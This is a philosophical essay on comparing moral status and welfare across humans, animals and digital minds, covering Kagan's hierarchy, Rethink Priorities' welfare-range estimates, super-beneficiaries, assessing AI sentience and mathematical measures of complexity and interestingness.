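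The explanation has to cover cases where the abilities add nothing to welfare. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it straight afterwards. They ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. This ability doesn't affect the human's welfare here, so giving the human's pain extra weight wouldn't count the ability twice, but it still seems to have no connection with how bad the pain is.

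Kagan's evidence that moral status matters is his own inclination to help a person rather than an animal when both would benefit equally. His example is a person and a mouse who each have a toothache. Lloyd agrees that the person's toothache is more important, but suggests a unitarian explanation. A toothache stops a person from working, learning or enjoying a conversation with friends, so the person probably has more at stake even if the two pains feel the same.

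To remove this difference, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who each unexpectedly stub a toe. The human was just walking, doing nothing in particular. The pain soon passes, and both immediately forget it. Lloyd sees no reason to think the human's pain matters more, and if the dog's pain were slightly worse, he would prevent that first. He admits that a hierarchical view could be consistent with this judgment if status made hardly any difference to small harms and much more to large ones. But we would then have to test that view with severe pains, and it is much harder to imagine a severe pain that has no further effect on a human's life.

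One can avoid the double counting by choosing capacities for *s* that don't affect *w*. A hedonist could measure welfare by pleasure and pain alone and let status depend on agency. But on theories that also count achievement or friendship as welfare, agency increases how much welfare someone has to lose, so it affects both *s* and *w*. Kagan thinks status should reflect both a being's capacity for welfare and its capacity for agency, which makes some overlap almost certain. Even a hedonist who avoided the overlap would need to explain why the same pain matters more when a better agent feels it.

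### Whether we can trust our judgements about animals

Kagan often supports hierarchy by describing a conflict between a person and an animal and saying which verdict he finds acceptable. Jeff Sebo, who reviewed Kagan's book, thinks everyone who counts morally counts equally, and he distrusts most of these verdicts. Elmore reports that Sebo thinks we tend to underestimate what animals can do, and that we underestimate their status because we favour our own species and don't want to change how we live. Sebo would rather give more weight to principles such as equal consideration and less to simple imaginary cases.

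We could try to correct for the bias by giving animals more weight than our first reactions suggest. Sebo replies that the same bias would affect our decision about how much more to give them.

Ouyang offers a similar explanation of why the argument from distribution seems convincing. An emperor in ancient China would have found it absurd that he should give most of what he had to ordinary people. Powerful people often mistake an arrangement that suits them for a just one. Humans have more power over mice than any emperor had over his subjects, who could at least complain or rebel, and the idea that we owe mice a great deal may seem absurd to us for the same reason.

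Elmore defends Kagan against Sebo. Elmore argues that even if a bias is widespread, that doesn't show Kagan was unable to correct for it by careful thought, and that Kagan is hardly an apologist for factory farming. Elmore adds that specialists in animal ethics may have fixed ideas of their own, since most of them reject hierarchy.

Kagan accepts part of Sebo's diagnosis. He writes that ignorance of animals' mental lives is nearly universal, and that most of us would place animals far too low if we had to judge their capacities directly. This doesn't prove that hierarchy is false, and a unitarian's confidence that all pain matters equally is also an intuition. But Kagan's argument depends on our finding a conclusion absurd, so it would be weakened more than the unitarian's if people are bad at recognising absurdity when their own advantages are at stake.

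### A few broad levels

Kagan says that three implications of his view may reasonably trouble us. The first is that there could be beings with a higher status than ours, which he thinks we should accept. The second is that some humans with severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people, though modal personism reduces the difference. The third is that some ordinary adults should have a slightly higher status than others, because their psychological capacities vary. In the formula, one woman might have an *s* of 1 and her sister an *s* of 0.99.

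Kagan isn't very troubled by this, because the differences between adults are tiny compared with the difference between an adult and a fly, and we could ignore them in practice. Ouyang replies that most people think the sisters are equal, not just that we should act as though they were.

For those who want more, Kagan suggests replacing the continuous scale with a few broad levels. He supports this with an idea he calls practical realism, that we should choose moral rules to suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation. If there were twenty levels, we would often put animals on the wrong one. Kagan expects about half a dozen at most, and offers this grouping purely as an illustration:

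- persons
- the animals closest to being persons, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- animals in the middle, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels
- lower animals, such as fish, reptiles and most birds
- insects and spiders

We would normally assign an animal's moral status by its species or by some larger biological group. Kagan allows exceptions when an individual is obviously unusual. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry and discussed next summer's plans, we should treat it as a person.

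With so few levels, all ordinary adults would almost certainly share one. This is better than declaring that status stops rising when it reaches the human range, because Kagan applies the same rule to fish. Arneson asks why small differences shouldn't count, and Kagan can answer that we are too bad at measuring them.

But that makes human equality depend on our limitations, as it does in the practical defence that Arneson considered. If a cheap and accurate brain scan could rank everyone's capacities, and we could easily remember the results, Kagan would have less reason to give the sisters the same status.

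Limited motivation is an even stranger basis for status, since rules based on it could protect animals less because people care less about them. Kagan says that if people couldn't bring themselves to treat severely impaired humans as no better than animals with similar minds, the best rules might give those humans a higher status. By the same reasoning, if people couldn't bring themselves to make sacrifices for mice, the best rules might give mice a lower status.

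Practical realism could even lead back to unitarianism. Kagan acknowledges that if we were hopeless at telling levels of moral status apart, the best rules might recognise only one level. He thinks this is too pessimistic, since we can usually tell a person from a fish. That is true, but it shows only that we could follow a hierarchical rule. Whether we should follow one still depends on whether the toothache and castaway examples and the argument from distribution are convincing.

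### How much depends on moral agency

Agency is important in Kagan's theory, but he means having preferences and acting on them, not moral agency. A hen that wants to reach a nest box and walks to it has this kind of agency, though nobody could hold her responsible for anything. Kagan thinks agency could be enough for a being to count morally even if it has no feelings, and his example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

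Brouwer and van der Deijl object that a thermostat also represents the temperature and acts to change it. Kagan told them that having beliefs and desires requires more complex representations and more varied responses than a thermostat has, but they doubt that any particular degree of complexity could mark where a thing starts to count morally. HAL, a computer that feels nothing, is also a problem for the formula. If welfare is only pleasure and pain, HAL's *w* is zero, so its weighted welfare is zero however high its status. Kagan needs either a broader theory of welfare or rights that don't depend on welfare.

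At the opposite extreme, McMahan (2021) describes imaginary beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. On Kagan's view, they count morally because they can suffer, but presumably have a very low status, so relieving a person's pain would be more important than relieving the same pain in one of them. The person's ability to make promises might be part of the reason, but so might her memory, imagination and plans.

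Autonomy has a clearer role in rights than in welfare. It is easier to see why it should affect what we may do to someone without her consent than why it should make her toothache matter more. As Lloyd explains, many philosophers think rights exist to protect people's control over their own lives, so a being with less of that control might have weaker rights. For example, many people would agree that we may not take one healthy person's organs to save five others, but may take one rabbit's organs to save five rabbits.

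Autonomy is still different from the ability to act for moral reasons. The man who can run a company but can't grasp a moral reason is rational, self-conscious and highly autonomous, so Kagan would count him as a person. Gaining a conscience might raise his status slightly by making his psychology richer, but so might learning to appreciate music. On Kagan's account, people would outrank dogs even if all people were like this man.

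## Measuring how much welfare different minds can have

A unitarian rejects Kagan's multiplier but still has to know how much welfare is at stake. If a hen's worst pain is as intense as a person's, an hour of either is equally bad. If it is a hundredth as intense, a hundred hens would have to suffer for an hour to equal one person's hour. The hens' interests get full weight in both cases, and only the size of those interests differs.

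The most comprehensive attempt to estimate those sizes is the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from 2021 to 2023 under the philosopher Bob Fischer. It covered 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, and expressed the welfare range of each as a fraction of the human range.

### What the project assumes

The project assumes hedonism, so it looks only for differences in pleasure and pain. It also assumes unitarianism, so it gives a unit of welfare the same value in any species. Together, these assumptions reduce the problem to how intense an animal's best and worst feelings are compared with a human's.

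A third assumption is symmetry, that a being's best possible state is as far above neutral as its worst is below. This assumption doesn't change the size of a being's range, but it does change our estimate of how much a reform would help. If the human range is −50 to 50, a chicken with a range of −5 to 5 has a tenth of the human range, and so does a chicken with a range of −9 to 1. But if both chickens are as badly off as they can be and a reform removes a quarter of their suffering, the first gains 1.25 units and the second gains 2.25.

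Rethink Priorities defines a human's best state as the average welfare of an average person in full health, not ecstasy. It chose this definition so that it could state its results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which health economists use to count lost years of healthy life.

### From behaviour to a number

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the project starts from theories of what feelings do. Pain may alert an animal to something bad and make it act. It may let the animal weigh hunger against danger on a single scale, or help it learn what to avoid. If so, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complicated decisions or have richer emotions might also have more intense feelings. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists over 90 traits that could be evidence of this, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability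 to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another.

I find this the weakest step in the method, because one animal might distinguish many more kinds of harm than another without feeling any of them more strongly.

As Duffy explains in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, the calculation then goes roughly like this:

1. Reviewers search the scientific literature and judge whether each species has each trait. The possible verdicts are "likely yes", "lean yes", "lean no", "likely no" and "unknown".
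2. A computer program turns each verdict into a probability. "Likely yes" becomes a random number between 0.75 and 1, for example, and "unknown" becomes zero. The program uses these probabilities to decide which traits the animal has, and repeats this 10,000 times.
3. In each run it adds up the animal's traits, giving five times the weight to traits that the researchers feel confident about.
4. It applies a formula to the total and divides the result by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
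5. It adjusts the answer for the speed of the animal's experience and multiplies it by the probability that the animal is sentient.
6. It pools the answers from several models, which differ in the traits they include and the formula they use.

The choice of formula greatly affects the estimated welfare range. Suppose the list had ten ordinary traits and two that count five times. A human with all of them would score 20, and an animal with five ordinary traits and one that counts five times would score 10. A model that adds up the traits gives the animal a welfare range of 10/20, or 0.5. A model that cubes the totals gives it 10³/20³, or 0.125. Another model divides the score for traits connected with feeling by the score for cognitive traits, so an animal that feels a lot and thinks little can score higher than a human. Duffy gave eight models equal weight because the researchers didn't know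 which was right.

The adjustment for speed uses the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Some animals still see separate flashes at rates where humans see a steady light, so they may experience more each second. The project gives this a 28% chance of mattering to welfare.

To estimate the probability of sentience, the researchers began with three colleagues' estimates from 2019. They then adjusted these by comparing each animal's traits with what human minds can do unconsciously. If people can learn to associate a smell with food without being aware of it, a fly's ability to do the same is little evidence that it is sentient. The median probability was 0.904 for chickens, 0.327 for salmon and 0.039 for silkworms. The formula includes an exponent of ¼ to keep the evidence from moving the estimates too far, and Duffy admits that ½ or ⅙ would have been just as justified.

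### The estimates

These are some of Rethink Priorities' published results, with a human's range set at 1. Under the model, the true figure has a 90% chance of lying between the low and high estimates. The zeros are due to rounding.

| | Median | Low (5th percentile) | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
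| Carp | 0.089 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 | 0.196 |

Each figure combines how much an animal can feel with how likely it is to feel anything. A figure of 0.3 could describe an animal that certainly has 30% of a human's range, or one with a 30% chance of having the full range. The table's figure for salmon is therefore too low for anyone who is sure that salmon are sentient.

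Rethink Priorities finds its own result, that bees have a wider range than salmon, implausible. The researchers kept it because they saw no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary, and because the two intervals overlap so much. One cause seems to be that the 2019 estimates of sentience didn't cover salmon, so the researchers gave salmon the starting probabilities for crabs, which were lower than those for bees.

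The researchers' own opinions also differ from the table. They are 70% confident that, if all the farmed vertebrates are sentient, none has more than twice the range of any other. They attribute the low scores of carp and salmon mainly to a lack of research. They are 65% confident that the ranges of humans and these vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other.

### One person and some chickens

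If a person and several chickens each spend an hour in the worst state they can be in, about three chickens are together as badly off as the person on the median estimate, since 1 / 0.332 is roughly 3. On the low estimate it takes 500 chickens, and on the high estimate two are more than enough.

A chicken's estimated welfare range of 0.332, relative to a person's, doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because total capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan. If a person lives for 80 years and a chicken could live for eight, the person's total capacity is 80 / (0.332 × 8), or about 30 times the chicken's. But Rethink Priorities point out that we seldom have to choose between creating a human life and creating a chicken's. More often we could spend the same money on a health programme for people or on better conditions for hens.

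For that choice we also need to know how badly off the hens are. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, hens in conventional cages are half as badly off as they could be, and hens in a cage-free system are a quarter as badly off as they could be. Moving one hen from a cage to a cage-free system for a year would then improve her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. Assuming symmetry, the median estimate makes this worth 0.25 × 0.332, or about 0.083 of a healthy year for a human, so moving 12 hens for a year would do as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life. It would take 2,000 hens under the low estimate and five under the high one.

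A charity that can free 200 hens for the price of one healthy year of human life should therefore help the hens if the median estimate is right, and the person if the low estimate is right. The interval is too wide to settle the choice, even if the method behind it is sound.

### Revisions and criticism

The project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, came out in 2024 and calls its results tentative. Fischer wrote in *New Open Access Book*, which announced it, that the basic method hadn't changed. The models had changed, and Brobin (2026) describes three of them in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*. One gives all species the same welfare range, one combines several facts about the animal's neurons, and one adds up 48 behavioural traits. The equal-range model is surprising because Rethink Priorities had left it out of the earlier estimates, partly to avoid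 being accused of favouring animals.

In 2026 the debate was still about these estimates. Brobin objects that the model treats traits as either present or absent, when many come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, but a bonobo's social life is probably far more complicated. He also thinks a list of 5,000 traits would give very different results from a list of 48, because cognitively sophisticated animals probably have a much larger number of narrow abilities.

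Missing research, by contrast, makes a little-studied species look less capable than it is, because the method scores an unknown trait as absent. But Rethink Priorities also says that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, perhaps because they mostly look for abilities they expect to find. It accepts that this might justify lowering the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

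Fischer agreed with all the limitations that Brobin listed. He called the models "toy models" and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He explained that the project is really based on a general argument that differences between species are likely to be small if hedonism is true, together with a policy of not assuming differences that nobody can justify. He still stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than ours.

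This makes the starting point very important. One reason to start near equality is that a hen that didn't mind fire would die as surely as a person who didn't, so evolution should have made both mind it a great deal. But pain only has to be strong enough to override the animal's other motives. If a hen's other feelings are faint, a faint pain might be enough to make her run from a fire, just as a whisper is enough to be heard in a quiet library. I don't know of any evidence that rules this out, and it would allow much larger differences than Fischer expects.

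Browning concludes that all the available ways of comparing welfare are imperfect, and that we have to choose between them case by case.

### Counting neurons

Neuron counts are a much simpler starting point. Duffy estimates that a chicken has 0.002439 times as many neurons as a human, or about one for every 410 a human has. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron counts, it would take 410 chickens instead of three to match one person, with each in the worst state they can be in. It would take moving about 1,640 hens out of cages, instead of 12, to equal one healthy human year. For pigs, the median welfare range estimate is nearly 100 times the neuron ratio, and for shrimp about 31,000 times.

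*Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* gives three reasons someone might use neuron counts to estimate moral weight. Species with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and intelligence may correlate with moral weight. Extra neurons may produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. And some morally important abilities may require a minimum capacity to process information. A neuron count is also harder to bias than a list of traits, since anyone who counts the neurons in the same brain should get about the same answer.

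But many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. Brobin finds Adam Shriver's case against neuron counts strong, and gives the example of neurons that we use for mathematics. He adds that neurons differ in size, firing speed and number of connections. Two brains with the same count could therefore have very different welfare ranges. Some adults also have more neurons than others, but we don't infer that they suffer more from the same burn. The appeal to intelligence is also a problem for hedonists, who have no reason to think a clever animal's toothache hurts more. And if an ability matters because it affects how much an animal can feel, it seems better to look for that ability directly.

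These are good reasons not to rely on neuron counts alone, but they don't show that the true ratio is closer to three than to 410.

Duffy included neuron counts as a ninth model with the same weight as each of the other eight, which explains why the intervals reach so low. Adding it changes the interval for chickens from 0.086–0.892 to 0.002–0.856. Because the model gets about 11% of the weight, its single tiny value fills the entire bottom 5% of the results. The median falls only slightly, from 0.368 to 0.327. The 0.002 therefore comes from one theory that disagrees with the rest, and a charity director shouldn't read it as the pessimistic end of a continuous range of evidence.

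In a comment on Brobin's article, Vasco Grilo suggested a way to put the two approaches on one scale. Suppose that an animal's welfare range relative to a human's is

*R* = (*N*<sub>animal</sub> / *N*<sub>human</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of neurons. Grilo found that *k* = 0.188 fits the book's estimates fairly well, though these also include the probability of sentience. For other values of *k*, the number of chickens that match one person changes enormously:

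| *k* | Chickens that match one person |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 410 |
| 2 | about 168,000 |

Grilo regards best guesses from 0 to 2 as reasonable. The good fit at 0.188 doesn't confirm the project's estimates because, as Brobin suggests, animals may need more neurons to have more of the cognitive abilities on the list. In that case, animals with more neurons would have more of the traits whether or not either had much to do with pain.

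### What the method leaves out

The project gives moral agency and culture no extra weight because it assumes unitarianism and hedonism. Unitarianism rules out weighting welfare by moral status, and under hedonism, virtue, knowledge and achievement count only through how they feel. Since the project assumes these views, its results are not evidence that moral agency and culture don't matter in other ways.

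Rethink Priorities thinks dropping hedonism would lower its animal estimates by about two-thirds. On the median estimate, nine chickens rather than three would then match a person. Its *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain make up a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it, so choosing another theory will probably change the differences between species by a factor of less than ten. Most people would agree that no amount of knowledge makes up for constant agony. But someone who thinks a life of great moral achievement is a hundred times better than a merely pleasant one would reject the tenfold limit. They would also have to consider how far great wickedness extends the range in the other direction.

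Moral agents get some credit indirectly. Many of the traits on the list involve complex thought and decisions, which moral agents need, and the method counts these traits as evidence of intense feeling. The method also assumes that humans have every trait, so an animal gets no credit for abilities that humans lack. For example, a goose gets no credit for any experience it has of navigating by the earth's magnetic field.

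### Whether guilt and pride widen the range

Humans can feel guilt, remorse, pride in having done right and shame at having done wrong, while chickens, as far as anyone knows, can't. Rethink Priorities thinks that a greater variety of feelings may be what sets humans apart, but that variety probably doesn't affect a welfare range if hedonism is true.

A mind's welfare range depends only on the highest and lowest welfare it can have. Suppose the worst physical pain a man can feel is −50 and the worst guilt is −30. If he could feel only one at a time, the ability to feel guilt would give him a new way to be miserable but leave his lowest point at −50. If the two added together, his lowest point would be −80.

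We don't know how feelings combine. Brobin mentions that anxiety might block out other emotions, leaving an animal's most intense experience no more intense than it would be without anxiety. Guilt may work the same way. Someone having a kidney stone attack probably isn't thinking about the friend he betrayed. But a father burned in a fire that he started, and that killed his child, seems worse off than a stranger with the same burns. Perhaps the pain crowds out the guilt while the pain is at its worst, and the guilt returns as soon as the pain eases. The guilt would then keep him close to his worst possible experience for much more of his life, without making that experience any worse.

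Researchers could ask people who have had both severe pain and severe remorse which was worse, and whether they ever felt the full force of both together. They could also check whether people who feel very little guilt describe their worst moments as less bad than others do. Such memories are unreliable, but they are better evidence than we have about chickens. The project's scale defines the best human state as the average welfare of a healthy person, which presumably already includes ordinary pride in a job well done.

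If guilt widens the range of human welfare, then the worst things that can happen to a person are worse than we thought, but this doesn't make a person's toothache any worse.

### Minds that get more out of less

Any comparison of welfare ranges allows for beings with wider ranges than ours. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gained so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that conscious machines might one day be somewhat like this. They distinguish super-beneficiaries, which gain superhuman amounts of welfare from a given quantity of resources, from super-patients, whose interests count for more because of their higher moral status. Unitarians reject the possibility of super-patients but have to take the possibility of super-beneficiaries seriously.

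A mind could be a super-beneficiary without a wide welfare range, simply because it needs little energy to run. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. If each had a life as good as the human's, the energy would produce 120 times as much welfare. A digital mind might also run thousands of times faster than a brain and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. A welfare range describes a single time and doesn't include this, which is why the animal estimates need an adjustment for the speed of experience.

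Some digital minds might also have wider welfare ranges. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution favored intense pain more than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Designers could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. The same argument casts doubt on the symmetry assumption for animals. If their pains are more intense than their pleasures, relieving a hen's suffering would be worth more than in the example of the 12 hens.

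Other theories of welfare make super-beneficiaries possible too. If welfare is getting what one wants, designers could build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. Some philosophers would say such a desire is too odd to count toward welfare. The strength of a machine's desires is also hard to determine. Economists represent an agent's preferences by a function *U*, and *aU* + *b* represents the same preferences for any positive *a*. The agent makes the same choices whether *a* is 1 or 1,000, so we can't tell from its choices whether it wants things a thousand times as much as we do. We could stipulate that every agent's desires have equal strength overall, but then a digital thermostat might get as much weight as a person.

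On an objective list theory, some minds could have more welfare than others because they are more virtuous. Shulman and Bostrom describe a digital mind that begins life with extensive moral knowledge and always wants to do right, whereas every adult human has done wrong. If virtue makes a life better for the one who lives it, this mind would be better off than any of us in that respect.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask which size of mind would produce the most welfare. Suppose that a budget can pay for 1,000 small minds or for one mind 1,000 times as large, and that a mind's welfare range grows as its size to the power *k*. The small minds have a total range of 1,000, counting each as 1. The large mind has a range of about 32 if *k* is 0.5, which favours building the small ones, and about 32,000 if *k* is 1.5, which favours building the large one. Minds of about human size would be best only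 if the relationship changed near our size, which they think would be a suspicious coincidence. By the same arithmetic, any *k* below 1 gives very large numbers of small animals a strong claim on our help.

A utilitarian who believed that super-beneficiaries existed would apparently have to give them all resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans keep 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the world astronomically richer, so humans might be nearly as content with 0.01% as with everything. At the present level of resources, 0.01% would not keep many people alive, so the compromise depends on that growth.

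### How many minds there are

Shulman and Bostrom list the ease of copying software as one way digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses a large group of minds with a super-beneficiary, which is supposed to be an individual that turns resources into welfare better than any human. A million copies of an ordinary mind may together outweigh us even if none of them is better at this than we are.

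If the number of copies matters, we have to know how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in a second place. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a mind in perfect sync, and each has the same headache. There are 1,000 headaches if we count every copy, but only one if we count distinct experiences.

If we count only distinct experiences, showing each of the 1,000 copies a slightly different shade of blue would turn one headache into 1,000, though none of the copies would feel any worse. But counting every copy is awkward too. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on two processors so that each can check the other, and it seems strange that adding the second processor would double the amount of pain. I think counting every copy is more plausible, because whether a mind in one building is suffering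 shouldn't depend on what happens to a mind in another. We would still have to decide when two processors are running two minds and when they are running one.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, which would stop people from winning elections by multiplying. Nothing similar works for welfare, because a law can't make each of 1,000 copies feel only a thousandth of a headache.

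If today's language models can feel anything, it is also unclear how many subjects of experience there are. One model can run a great many conversations at once, and the subject might be the whole model, a single conversation or the character the model plays in it. A welfare range of 0.1 would have very different implications if it applied to one subject than if it applied to each of ten million.

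### Animal evidence and machines trained on text

Rethink Priorities plans to work on AI cognition and digital minds in 2026. A list of traits that works tolerably well for animals may not work for AI systems trained on human writing.

If a lame hen learns to choose feed that contains a painkiller, pain is a good explanation, because she can't be copying written accounts of pain. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people in distress, so it could say it was in distress whether or not it felt anything. The same is true if it seems to have a concept of itself or to worry about the future. Since the method counts humans as having every trait and scores each trait as present or absent, a good imitation of a human could get a score close to 1.

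The method could also make the opposite mistake. A system without a body or offspring can't guard a wound or look after its young, and the method scores a trait as absent if researchers can't establish that it's present. It might therefore give a low score to a machine that had intense feelings of a kind no animal has. We can't assume the two mistakes would cancel out.

The method discounts any ability that human minds can exercise unconsciously, and it might be worth adapting this rule to discount anything a system could produce by imitation alone. To find out what that includes, researchers might train a model on text that never mentions feelings and see which signs of feeling it still shows. But people's likes and fears influence almost everything they write, even recipes, so it would be hard to remove every trace.

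Researchers could also look inside the system for a process that does what pain seems to do in animals, such as interrupting other tasks, weighing different harms on one scale and changing later behaviour. Finding one would be better evidence of pain than anything the system writes about itself, but it would not show how intense the pain was. A programmer could multiply the signal by a thousand where it begins and divide it by a thousand wherever the system uses it, and the system would behave as before. It is hard to believe that this would make its pain a thousand times worse.

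## Complexity and interestingness as measures of value

Welfare ranges concern only how good or bad a mind can feel. Some people think that a mind, a life or a world also has value for its structure, novelty or richness, apart from how pleasant it is. They often call this quality interestingness. If they are right, a human might be worth more than a hen because human minds are more complex or interesting, even if both can suffer equally. Philosophers have described this kind of value, and mathematicians have several ways to measure complexity.

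### Diversity brought under unity

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that things have intrinsic value according to their degree of organic unity. A thing has more organic unity if its parts are more diverse but equally unified, or more unified but equally diverse. A heap of sand contains millions of grains, but nothing holds them together. A string quartet combines four different lines into one piece, so it has more organic unity than the heap or a single long note.

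Nozick ranked people above animals, animals above plants and plants above rocks, and observed that organic unity gives the same order. He hoped organic unity would account for about 90% of the differences in intrinsic value, and said that 60% would be a good start. These figures were targets, because he had no way of measuring organic unity. He also thought that we often can't compare it between things of very different kinds, such as a symphony and a wolf.

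Since Nozick began with the ranking, its agreement with organic unity gives us little new reason to believe it. A wolf's organs are about as diverse and as closely integrated as ours, so if people have more organic unity than wolves, the difference must be mostly in our minds. But a woman torn between three careers and two religions has a more diverse but less unified mental life than a contented shepherd, and without a formula for weighing diversity against unity, we can't say which of them has more organic unity.

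G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities has a similar name but makes a different claim, that the value of a whole may differ from the total value its parts would have outside it. Suppose a man enjoys watching someone suffer. Pleasure is usually good, but his pleasure seems to make things worse. Thomas Hurka distinguishes two explanations in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*. Moore's was that the parts keep their value and the whole has a further value, here a negative one. Korsgaard has defended the other, that the pleasure itself loses its value in this setting. Someone could accept either explanation without thinking that diverse and unified things are better than simple ones.

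### Knowledge that organises other knowledge

Hurka's own measure is more precise than Nozick's, and he applies it to what people know and do. In a recorded lecture (University of Oxford, 2024), he describes knowledge and achievement as parallel goods, in that we know something by making our minds match the world and achieve something by making the world match a goal in our minds. He rejects the view that knowledge is valuable because arriving at a true belief is one kind of achievement.

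In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka argued that knowledge is better when it is more general. A belief can be more general by covering more of space and time and more objects, or by organising more other beliefs. The law of gravity applies to every planet and helps explain the tides, while the number of blades of grass on one lawn explains almost nothing. According to Joseph Moore's summary of Hurka's more recent account for the Practical Ethics blog, knowledge is also more valuable when the truths it explains are varied and precise, and achievements are more valuable when they use varied, precise and well-structured means.

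A simple version of the measure counts how many other beliefs each belief explains, then adds up the counts. Suppose one principle explains four laws, and each law explains five facts. The principle explains all 24 of the other beliefs, and the four laws explain 20 between them, for a total of 44. Someone who knows 25 unrelated facts has as many beliefs but scores 0. We could score plans the same way, by counting how many smaller goals each goal organises.

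On this measure, most people would probably score far above any dog, but a physicist would also score above a farmer who knows his animals, his neighbours and his land. That ranking might be acceptable in Hurka's theory, which concerns which lives contain more valuable knowledge, but it would be much harder to accept as a ranking of whose pain matters more.

Nick Bostrom discusses interestingness in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what could make life worthwhile once technology has solved our practical problems. He distinguishes feeling bored from having an objectively boring life. Technology might one day rid us of the feeling by altering our brains. But if a man with an altered brain spent a thousand years happily counting blades of grass, many people would still call his life boring. To defend that judgement, they need a standard that doesn't depend on how he feels.

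### Three strings, five measures

Mathematicians usually define complexity for strings of 0s and 1s, because a computer can store almost any record in that form. We can compare the main measures by applying them to three strings, each a million digits long:

- A million zeros.
- The results of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
- The answers to a million chess problems. A fixed rule generates a list of positions, and each digit is 1 if White can force a win from that position and 0 if not.

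Suppose half of the chess answers are 1, and the shortest program that produces them is 10,000 bits long. The program contains the rules of chess and tries every continuation, which would take far longer than the universe has existed.

Claude Shannon's entropy measures how unpredictable a source of symbols is. If the source produces symbol *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, its entropy in bits per symbol is

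*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A source that produces only zeros has an entropy of 0 bits per digit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so the million coin tosses contain about a million bits. If we estimate the probabilities by counting digits, the solutions to the million chess problems contain a million bits too, because half of them are 1. We therefore can't use entropy in this form to distinguish them from noise.

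Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string and then stops. If *U* is a universal computer and |*p*| is the length of program *p*, then

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

The shortest program that outputs the zeros is perhaps 100 bits long. The coin tosses almost certainly need about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The chess answers need 10,000 bits. Kolmogorov complexity therefore reflects the simple rules behind the chess answers, but it is a hundred times higher for the coin tosses. It would also be higher for random letters than for most novels of the same length, so it does not measure worth.

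In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring how long a short program has to run. In one common version, the logical depth of a string is

*D*<sub>*s*</sub>(*x*) = min { *T*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| ≤ *K*(*x*) + *s* },

where *T*(*p*) is the number of steps the program takes and *s* is a small allowance. The limit on length is necessary because a long program could contain any string ready-made and simply print it. For coin tosses, that is also roughly what the shortest program does, so both they and the zeros are shallow. The chess answers are extremely deep, unless there is a shortcut that nobody has found. Depth seems to capture something we admire in a brain, which took billions of years to evolve. But a tapeworm's nervous system took just as long.

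Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity in 1996 to separate a thing's regularities from its accidents. We first describe a set *A* of strings that share the regularities, then say which member of the set we mean. The whole description takes about

*K*(*A*) + log<sub>2</sub> |*A*|

bits, where |*A*| is the number of strings in the set. Effective complexity is the length of the first part, *K*(*A*), for the simplest set that keeps the whole description close to the shortest possible. For coin tosses, the set contains every string of a million digits. We can describe it in a few words, and the remaining million bits are accidents. The effective complexity of the chess answers is at most 10,000 bits, however long the program runs.

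In practice, someone may have to decide what counts as an accident. Most readers see a misprint in an old encyclopedia as an accident, but a historian of printing sees it as a clue.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, is about learning. An observer's model of the world lets it describe what it has seen more briefly. The total length *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. Something is interesting to the extent that studying it makes this total shorter:

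*I* = *L*<sub>before</sub> − *L*<sub>after</sub>.

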